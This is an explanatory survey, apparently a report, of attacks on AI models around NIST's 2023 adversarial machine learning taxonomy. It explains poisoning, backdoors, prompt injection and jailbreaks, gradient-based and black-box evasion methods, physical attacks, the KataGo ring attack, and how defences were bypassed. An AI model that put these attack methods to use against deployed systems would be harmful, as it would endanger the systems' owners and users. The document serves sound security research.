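# The newest and most threatening attacks on AI models at the time of NIST's 2023 call for comments

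## What did NIST ask in 2023, and what counts as an attack on an AI model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Spam filters, face-recognition gates and chatbots learn their behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary programs follow rules that somebody wrote. Attackers can exploit this by slipping bad examples into the training data, finding inputs that the trained system handles wrongly, or questioning the system until its answers reveal something about the people whose records it was trained on.

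On 8 March 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI models and asked the public for comments. The invitation, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), contained four questions. The first was: "What are the latest attacks that threaten the existing landscape of AI models?" NIST also asked which recent defences were likely to last, which trends in AI might transform industry or society (and what weaknesses they would bring), and whether any new terms in the field needed a standard definition.

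Comments closed on 30 September 2023, nearly seven months after the call opened. NIST chose a long window because it hoped to attract contributions and keep the taxonomy up to date. The newest attack at the deadline could therefore be one that nobody had published in March.

The question also combines two separate tests, how new an attack is and how threatening it is. A month-old attack can work only in a laboratory, while a trick from the early days of spam filtering can still do damage. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST trace attacks on spam filters back to 2004 and the poisoning of training data to 2006 in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), the draft on which NIST wanted comments. That draft replaced an earlier one, which NIST had circulated in October 2019 (NIST, 2019).

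### What a model is, and how it learns

A program that recognises road signs, for example, contains a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The formula takes a photograph as a list of pixel values and produces a probability for each possible sign. At the start the parameters are arbitrary, so the probabilities are too. Training means giving the program many correctly labelled photographs and adjusting the parameters until the probabilities fit the labels. Large language models have billions of parameters but are trained in broadly the same way.

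The computer adjusts the parameters using a loss function, which measures the model's error. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a photograph of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the probability is only 0.1. During training, the computer looks for parameters that make the average loss over all the examples small.

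Trying parameters at random would take forever. Instead the computer works out the gradient, which tells it, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that one number went up slightly. Then it moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Attackers also use gradients, because the same calculus works on the input. With the parameters held fixed, an attacker can calculate how the loss changes with each pixel of a photograph, which shows how to alter the photograph to increase the model's error on it. This calculation requires the parameters. An attacker without them can only send inputs and study the outputs.

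Each such exchange is a query. Once training is over and the model is in use (the deployment stage), most outsiders can only query it, because the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to the answers. An answer may be a label alone or a label with the model's confidence in it. The confidence helps anyone trying to find out where the model goes wrong.

The road-sign program is predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number. Generative AI outputs text, images or other content. A language model is a generative model trained on text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting repeatedly, adding each result to the text so far. The text it starts from is called the prompt. In a finished product, the prompt usually contains more than the user typed. The developer's standing instructions come first, and the product may add a web page or an email that the user wants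 summarised. The model receives all of this as one run of text, which indirect prompt injection exploits.

### What counts as an attack

Oprea and Vassilev count only deliberate acts as attacks, which excludes failures caused by design flaws or unbalanced data. They also set aside break-ins to the platform on which a model runs, and concentrate on what an attacker can do through the model's public interface with inputs that the system would normally accept. This second limit isn't strict, since their list of attacker capabilities includes tampering with source code, and one method they describe for copying a model relies on electromagnetic emissions from the hardware.

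Within those limits, they sort attacks by the stage at which the attack happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities, and knowledge.

Attacks during training are poisoning attacks, in which the attacker controls some of the examples, their labels, the parameters, or the code. A deployed model is open to evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, and to privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training and later sets it off by putting a chosen trigger into an input. According to Oprea and Vassilev, this is the only attack in the literature that requires control over both training and test data.

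Attacks on AI models can be classified by which of the three traditional goals of computer security they violate. An attack on availability degrades the model indiscriminately. Both poisoning and energy-latency attacks can do this, the latter through inputs that increase the computing time and electricity needed for each answer. An attack on integrity makes the model give wrong outputs, often only on the few inputs that the attacker cares about, which makes the attack harder to notice. Privacy attacks include membership inference, which determines whether a given record was in the training data. Others reconstruct records, get a generative model to output passages it has memorised, or estimate an overall fact about the data, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. Model extraction is a privacy attack that targets the model itself.

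The draft has six capabilities:

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change some of the training examples | Data poisoning, backdoors |
| Model control | Change the parameters, or send malicious updates to a model that many parties train together | Model poisoning |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs that the deployed model receives | Evasion, backdoors |
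| Label limit | Supply training examples, but not their labels | Clean-label poisoning |
| Source code control | Change the learning algorithm's code, or a library it depends on | Backdoors |
| Query access | Send inputs and receive answers | Black-box evasion, energy-latency attacks, all privacy attacks |

"Label limit" is an odd entry because it names something the attacker lacks, which is control over how the examples they submit are labeled. It is worth including because the situation is realistic. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects suspected malware, but the service assigns the label using anti-virus signatures or some other outside method.

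Attackers are classified by how much they know about the system, from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data. Oprea and Vassilev explain that this very strong assumption is made to test a system or a defence against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can only send queries. Oprea and Vassilev call black-box attacks the most practical, since ordinary users have the same access. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. Under their definition, someone who downloads an openly released model is a gray-box attacker, because they have every parameter but none of the training data. Most people would call that white-box in everyday usage, because the parameters are enough to compute gradients.

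A 2008 attack on spam filters by Nelson and colleagues shows how this classification works. They designed spam emails padded with words common in legitimate mail, so that a filter that learned from them would start to misclassify messages. The attack takes place at the training stage, and its goal is to disrupt availability by making the filter unreliable for all its users. The capability it requires is control of training data, which a spammer gets by sending mail. Oprea and Vassilev class the attacker's knowledge as white-box because Nelson and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the training data and the algorithm.

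The taxonomy describes what an attack requires and what it is for, but not how likely anyone is to try it. Oprea and Vassilev define risk by how far an event threatens a system and how bad the result would be, then state that putting numbers on the likelihoods is outside their scope. The draft was therefore not designed to answer the half of NIST's first question that concerns threat.

### One sentence on prompt injection

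The draft's main chapters cover evasion (seven pages), poisoning (eight) and privacy (five). The draft emphasizes poisoning as a practical concern, citing a Microsoft report that ranked it as the most critical vulnerability of machine learning systems in production.

Oprea and Vassilev give prompt injection one sentence on page 36, in a section on chatbots near the end, where they write that such attacks have recently emerged as an effective way to trigger bad behaviour. The term appears once more a page later, in a remark that adversarial testing by people and training on human feedback seem to make chatbots more resistant. The glossary defines prompt injections as malicious instructions that cause a generative system to produce text on a topic its designers had prohibited. That is close to what most people now call a jailbreak, in which a user gets a language model to produce what it was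 trained to refuse. The definition does not mention a third party who hides instructions in a document that the model reads for someone else.

In the same section, the paper warns that an attacker might change the subject of a conversation without the user noticing, so that the chatbot gives misleading or harmful advice. It adds that harms of this kind go beyond those in its own classification.

Their method partly explains this. They based the taxonomy on a survey of published research. A search of one preprint archive for papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 and 2022 gave more than 5,000 results, and by July 2024 a similar search found more than 11,354 papers since 2021, according to slides by Vassilev. Such a survey reflects what academics have worked on over a decade, which in early 2023 was mostly image classifiers and similar systems. Researchers had hardly had time to write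 about systems that paste strangers' web pages into a language model's prompt.

A large literature on attacks is weak evidence of danger. Oprea and Vassilev concede in their closing discussion that "not all attacks are as practical as they need to be" to threaten real deployments. They also leave open whether property inference, which estimates overall facts about a training set, poses any real privacy risk to the people whose data went in. Elsewhere they write more confidently that attacks on machine learning have succeeded under real-world conditions. But researchers produced the physical examples they describe, such as printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. These demonstrations are much stronger evidence of danger than simulations, but much weaker evidence than catching someone using such an attack for gain.

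### The editions of 2024 and 2025

The final version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), came out in January 2024, about three months after comments closed. It kept the old categories of evasion, poisoning and privacy for predictive AI, and added a separate taxonomy of about fifteen pages for generative AI. The new taxonomy has sections on the supply chain (attacks that arrive with data or models from someone else), direct prompt injection by the user, and indirect prompt injection by a third party. Prompt injection, which had only one sentence in the March 2023 draft, became the core of the generative AI chapter.

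They also added a goal for attackers, "abuse", which the March 2025 edition renamed "misuse". In SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, Vassilev said the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards. In a misuse attack, someone gets around a model's restrictions to produce harmful output, so the taxonomy now had a category for jailbreaks.

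The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) renamed the "direct prompt injection" section "direct prompting", divided supply-chain attacks into poisoned data and poisoned models, and added short sections on evasion and poisoning in the real world. It also gave every attack an identifying number. The resulting index lists evasion of a predictive model only under integrity, but it lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, and plain prompt injection under those three and misuse. Sorting attacks by goal worked well when each technique served one goal, but it separates them much less when a single technique, putting instructions into a prompt, can serve nearly all the goals.

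The 2025 edition was also the first with a section on agents, which are language models connected to tools so that their output causes actions such as sending mail or running code. The section is less than a page long, and the taxonomy covered agents about as briefly as it had covered prompt injection in 2023. The older attacks were still relevant because, as Vassilev and colleagues noted in the same edition, predictive systems still dominated industrial use of AI.

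No edition later than the March 2025 one by Vassilev and colleagues seems to exist. NIST (2025) announced a plan to update the document every year, but its page for that edition lists only small corrections. On 1 April 2025, NIST replaced the file with a version that changed the authors' affiliations and improved the text descriptions of the figures. On 3 June, it noted an error on page x, where the index of attacks begins, and left the fix for a future revision. The OECD's policy database entry, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), still described the March 2025 edition after an update in May 2026.

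NIST does not appear to have published the comments. The page with the draft and its history (NIST, 2023) lists only a link to a resource centre as supplementary material, whereas the website for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) directs readers to the public comments on that framework's drafts. In March 2023 Oprea and Vassilev named the bodies that had commented on an earlier version, including the National Security Agency, the FBI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and Google. The 2024 edition by Vassilev and colleagues thanks everyone who responded but names nobody. The comments are subject to release under the US Freedom of Information Act, but until someone requests them, it is hard to say whether the new chapter on generative AI came from the commenters' answers or from the team's own reading.

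## How can one judge whether an attack threatens systems in use?

NIST asked about threat, but Oprea and Vassilev left the likelihood of attacks out of their draft. Anyone who wants to know whether an attack endangers real systems has to look elsewhere. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. What access does the attacker need?
2. What does the attack cost in money, time and skill?
3. How often does it succeed against a defender who knows about it and adapts?
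4. How much harm follows if it succeeds?
5. Has anyone seen attackers use it?

Research papers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attack reaches its goal. Suppose a paper shows that an attack gets strangers through a face-recognition gate 95% of the time. The figure would be the same if the attacker first had to steal the model's parameters, if each attempt took an expert a month, or if a guard stood next to the gate. It measures only how often the attack succeeds, and it is an incomplete measure even of that if the gate was undefended during the tests.

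Low success rates against a defence need the same suspicion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined nine defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Several made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, so standard attacks failed even though inputs that fooled the model still existed. The researchers designed attacks around this weakness and got past seven of the nine. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the tests included adaptive attacks like these, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

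*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) points out that an attack paper has to break only one version of one model under favourable conditions, while readers expect a defence to hold across many models and against attackers who adapt. Some attacks, for example, reconstruct training records from the updates a model computes as it learns, and they work best when each update comes from a single record. Zhang also counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The imbalance doesn't prove exaggeration, since a young field may need to find its weaknesses first. But these incentives would be expected to produce many successful attacks even if few of them worked outside the laboratory.

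### Repeated attempts

A low success rate can mislead in the other direction, because many attackers can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at 299.

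If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so an attack that works 1% of the time takes 100. At one cent per attempt, a success costs a dollar on average. A spammer can tolerate a hundred failures, but someone wearing eyeglasses made to fool a border-control camera probably can't tolerate two.

The formula breaks down when attempts are not independent. An attack that always works on 1% of systems and never works on the rest also has a measured success rate of 1%, but the chance that any of 100 attempts against one randomly chosen system succeeds is still only 1%. Most real cases lie in between. If the average success rate stays at 1%, differences between targets can only lower the chance of success below 63%, because extra attempts add nothing when the attack would have succeeded anyway or cannot succeed at all.

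Attacking 100 companies once each doesn't necessarily make the attempts independent. If the companies all bought the same filter from the same vendor, an input will probably either work against all of them or fail against all of them.

Defenders also react. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) includes a case study of Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers are there to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. An attacker's hundredth attempt may therefore never reach the model it is meant to fool.

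Attackers also learn, which raises their chances of success again. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), one practitioner described users who tried different comments to see which ones set off the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they had found. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested an attack on a malware detector in commercial use and found that examining more candidate changes at each step brought diminishing returns once the attack was already examining many.

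### What practitioners reported

Oprea and Vassilev cite a Microsoft report for the claim that poisoning is the most critical vulnerability of deployed systems. The report, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), is based on interviews at 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each one, Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security (sometimes the same person). They went through a list of attacks and asked which one would hurt the organisation most. Poisoning was chosen ten times, model stealing six times and adversarial examples twice. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because few of the organisations had anything like cars or drones. The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.

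This ranking shows what the organisations worried about, which is much weaker evidence than the draft's wording suggests. Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning ranked first because people remembered Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst said that the field "looks futuristic" and that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware.

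Grosse and colleagues came closer to measuring attacks. They ran an anonymous survey of 139 people who work with machine learning, and asked whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, or 17.3%, and the survey asked them to describe what had happened:

| What the 24 descriptions contained | Number |
|---|---|
| An attack on machine learning | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
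| Another security problem, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

Even the five cases need careful interpretation. Two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose. In another, job applicants spammed a system to find out what worked. The remaining two were poisoning, one of which was described only vaguely. In the other, a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

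That last case needed no mathematics at all, only a grievance and access to the labels.

Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so nobody should read 5 in 139 as the rate for industry as a whole. Their survey also gives a reason to distrust rankings of worries. They slipped in an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the model after training, and some participants reported high concern about it. (As a group, they did rate it lower than the real attacks.)

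### Do real attackers need gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues posted their paper in December 2022, about ten weeks before NIST's call. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that research concentrates on powerful algorithms that those attackers have no reason to run.

Apruzzese and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check. When the researchers examined these phishing pages by hand, they found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, they found evasion tricks that were decades old but no evidence that attackers had used gradients.

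However, this sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If a skilled attacker had optimised a page so well that the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence, the experts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, but that nobody can prove it yet. They want more research on how to recognise adversarial examples after an attack.

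Their argument about cost seems stronger to me than their argument from silence would be on its own.

 

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners' attack was almost twice as good by the usual academic measure, which counts queries, but an attacker who needed to act quickly might prefer the third-place team's.

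Apruzzese and colleagues also went through the 1,549 papers that the four main security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

A larger survey appeared in November 2023, weeks after NIST's deadline. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models, and compared the answers with what researchers assume about six common attacks. Each attack was possible in some of the systems. But researchers often overestimated what attackers could do, especially how much training data an outsider can alter and how many queries a model's owner will allow. If outsiders can access only 1% of a company's data, most published poisoning attacks won't work against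 its models.

This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' complaint about typical experiments, but companies still have reason to worry. As Grosse and colleagues note, some attacks need only small budgets, and an attacker can choose one of those.

The dispute has lasted longest over network intrusion detectors, which search traffic for signs of a break-in. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) appeared during NIST's comment period, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reached much the same conclusion about gradient-based attacks. Real attackers can't see a deployed detector's gradients, and its owner doesn't let outsiders query it. They also can't change the features of network traffic freely, because the features constrain one another. Simple changes made without information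 from the detector are more practical.

Those reasons apply to a detector hidden inside a company's network, but not to a chatbot that anyone can question all day or a model whose parameters anyone can download.

Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that ordinary hacking of the software around a model is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model, if the attacker can get into the system. In late 2022, for instance, attackers uploaded a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, and collected private files from computers that installed it.

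### Missing reports and incident databases

Attacks may go unreported because nobody notices them. A successful evasion attack gets a malicious email marked as legitimate or a malicious file marked as clean, which looks the same as the system's normal output. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly had no means of detecting attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Companies that do notice an attack may prefer not to disclose it. Anonymous surveys reduce the embarrassment of admitting to an attack, but they can't reveal attacks that respondents never noticed.

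This reply is stronger for some attacks than for others. When fraud causes a loss, somebody will eventually investigate, even if they never work out how the criminals fooled the model. But copying a model through its public interface, or checking whether a certain patient's record was in the training data, takes nothing that the owner would miss. The lack of reported attacks is therefore some evidence against widespread fraud by evasion, but hardly any evidence about privacy attacks.

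Kumar and colleagues proposed a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning as one remedy. It would extend ATT&CK, in which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes the techniques of known hackers. Researchers would register their new attacks there too, so that security analysts could see everything in one place. MITRE has since built such a catalogue, called ATLAS.

ATLAS labels each of its case studies as an exercise or an incident. In an exercise, researchers or hired testers attack a system to see whether they can. Exercises help in judging access and harm, but they aren't evidence of what criminals do. An incident involves a real attacker, but not necessarily a clever attack on a model. The malicious PyTorch package, for example, counts as an incident. The number of entries in ATLAS is a poor measure of how common an attack is, because researchers publish their successes,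 while victims often don't disclose attacks.

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI systems, and many of its entries are accidents with no attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in 2022 and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. Their search would have missed any attacks that nobody had noticed or disclosed.

### Putting a number on the risk

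Some researchers have tried to supply the estimates that NIST left out. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a tool that ranks the attacks on a particular system. The system's owner picks one kind of attacker, such as an employee or a customer, and answers questions such as how easily that attacker could alter the model's inputs and how bad it would be if training data leaked. The answers about security and harm become numbers between zero and one. The software matches them with the conditions that each attack requires, looks up success rates from published experiments on similar systems, and calculates a score for every attack.

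This tool assesses access, skill, success and harm for one system and one attacker, which a general ranking of attacks can't do. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and report that the results agreed closely with experts' analysis. However, its success rates come from the same literature that Grosse and colleagues found too generous in its assumptions about attackers, and its inputs don't include records of real attacks. The agreement shows that the tool can stand in for an expert, but nobody has yet checked its rankings against the attacks that such systems later suffer.

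## How do altered inputs fool a classifier, and who has used them?

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as road signs by type or emails into spam and legitimate mail. An evasion attack changes an input so that its true category stays the same but the classifier's answer doesn't. Write x for the original input, y for its correct label, f for the model and d for the change. The attacker looks for

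the d that maximises L(f(x + d), y), where no entry of d is larger than e in size

L is the loss function from training, so a large loss means the model gives the correct label a low probability. The bound e keeps the change small. In the usual test on images, every pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Some researchers instead limit the length of d (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest hardly change. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, minimises the loss on that label.

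Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. had independently found ways to build such inputs with gradients ten years before NIST's 2023 call for comments, according to the 2025 edition of Oprea and Vassilev's taxonomy.

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

d = e × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The attacker moves every pixel value by the full e in whichever direction raises the loss.

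A very simple classifier shows why changes too small to see can flip an answer. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 features by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is positive. Some weights are positive and some negative, with an average size of 0.01, and a certain photograph of a stop sign scores +1.5. An attacker shifts every feature by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score. The sizes of the weights add up to 100, so the score falls by 0.02 × 100 = 2, to −0.5, and the classifier no longer answers "stop sign".

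Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the score typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth of the worst possible shift. A classifier can therefore handle noise from a camera well and still be fooled by someone who has the gradient. With 100 features instead of 10,000, the worst possible shift would also be only 0.02.

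Neural networks aren't linear, so the gradient changes as the input moves, and one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones. The attacker starts from a random change within the bound and repeats

new d = clip(old d + a × sign(gradient at x + old d))

where a is the step size and "clip" cuts back any entry that has gone past e. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use ten steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale, with a bound of 8, to attack images during training.

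The attacker doesn't always need to repeat the calculation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed small perturbations that each mislead a network on most images, and found that they also mislead networks of other designs.

### Attacks without the parameters

An outsider who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient. If the service returns its confidence, the attacker can nudge one feature up, then down, and compare the two results. Doing this for 10,000 features would take 20,000 queries for one step, so practical methods try random directions or use a statistical model to choose the next query.

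The Boundary Attack works even against services that return only a label. It starts with an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct answer. The final input looks almost like the original but lies just on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. A successor, HopSkipJumpAttack, needs fewer queries because it estimates the slope of the boundary.

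Oprea and Vassilev's 2025 edition reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an online service but could not make that many attempts at a passport gate.

In a transfer attack, the attacker can fool a model without first querying it. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full access to its gradients to craft altered inputs, and then submits those inputs to the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. Some attackers query the target to label the substitute's training data, while others attack several substitutes at once and don't use the target until the final attack. Demontis and colleagues found that success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence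 that the target is safe, since a better substitute might have worked.

### Road signs, glasses and malware

A printed attack has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, and despite the camera's limitations. Attackers therefore maximise the average loss over many simulated views of the altered object, a method called expectation over transformation. Sharif and colleagues designed the eyeglass frames already mentioned, which can also make the wearer pass as another person. Eykholt and colleagues' road-sign stickers worked in various physical environments. Object detectors, which must find a sign in a scene before naming it, are harder to fool because they examine many overlapping boxes at different scales, but researchers fooled them with an attack called ShapeShifter.

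Malware is harder to alter than an image, because a program with altered bytes may not run. Two groups that attacked detectors of malicious domains, network intrusions and phishing found that methods designed for images produced traffic and web pages that could not exist. Pierazzi and colleagues started from changes that a programmer could make and produced working Android malware that evaded detection. But changes to malware needn't be small, because no person checks that the file still resembles the original.

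Commercial detectors have failed such tests. Researchers found a universal way to bypass the malware detector made by the security company Cylance. Researchers also got past Proofpoint's email filter by training a copy of its model and studying the copy. The 2025 edition describes both as demonstrations by researchers that "did not result in attacks in the wild".

### The attack on KataGo

The most striking new evasion attack at the time of NIST's call targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat KataGo. They posted their first results in November 2022, and the version they published in 2023 includes tests on a KataGo network released on 17 May, during the comment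 period.

KataGo's input is the board position, which an opponent can alter only by making legal moves, so the bound e has no equivalent here.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead had their program play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own turns. While planning its moves, the program queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker using this method needs a copy of KataGo to query but doesn't need access to its parameters.

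Their first attacker exploited a quirk of the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without look-ahead search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games and was trained with 0.13% of the computing used for KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

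So they trained a new attacker against the repaired program. This one draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. In general, the attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

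Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the games and learned the trick. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The attacking program won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against. People using the same trick have beaten both programs.

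From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. That stopped the original attacker, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two stronger repairs. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move, and searching 4,096 is enough to beat the best humans.

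| KataGo version | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no repair | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
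| December 2023, more such training | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, more such training | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

Searching more positions helps KataGo but doesn't stop the attack. It still lost 36 of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's search was increased to 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research group behind the study.

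The separately trained attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, and it lost to ring attacks too. They found one other weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, but the other attacks were mostly variations on the ring. A KataGo developer also pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the attacks on the transformer and on the version with nine rounds of repair were still ring attacks.

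This attack ranks low as a threat because losing a game of Go does little harm. It still matters because three serious attempts to repair the program failed, even though Go should have been an easy case to defend. The program is far better than any human, its opponent has few options each turn, and a novice can learn to spot the ring in minutes.

### Documented criminal use

Criminals have fooled classifiers with much cruder methods. The best documented cases in Oprea and Vassilev's 2025 edition concern ID.me, which checks people's identities by face recognition for US state agencies. In the second half of 2020, ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. The people behind them wanted to claim unemployment benefits introduced during the pandemic. The edition doesn't report how many attempts succeeded.

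Another attempt did succeed. In 2022, US federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man, wearing wigs, had got fake driver's licences verified through ID.me as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

The edition also gives figures for the phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. Among 4,600 samples that an image classifier had marked as uncertain, they identified 100 adversarial examples, or about 2%. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images. (Apruzzese and colleagues start from some 9,000 uncertain samples, and the edition leaves the difference unexplained.)

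These cases show that attackers evade deployed classifiers for money, but not that they use the methods common in the research literature. All of the cases predate the call, so criminal evasion was not the "latest" attack in 2023.

### Why defences kept failing

Researchers have proposed many defences against small perturbations, and other researchers have broken most of those they examined closely. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors of adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues beat seven defences in *Obfuscated Gradients*, and Tramèr and colleagues later beat thirteen more, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed were ineffective.

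The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient less useful to an attacker without making the model harder to fool. It can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined models that read marks on ballot papers. Some of these models gave one answer a probability of 1 and the other 0. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic then turned the gradient into zero, so an attack based on it had no direction to follow. Using a different loss function gave the attacker a usable gradient again.

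Other defences mask gradients by adding randomness or a step that has no useful slope. Athalye and colleagues developed a way around such steps. The attacker runs the defence normally to get the model's answer, but replaces the step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that compressed and reconstructed each image before the model classified it. The model kept 78.84% accuracy under projected gradient descent with full access. A black-box attack cut that to 48.76%, which is suspicious because an attacker who knows less should not do better. With a smooth approximation, accuracy fell to 0.98%. Some other compression defences in the same tests lost little accuracy to this method.

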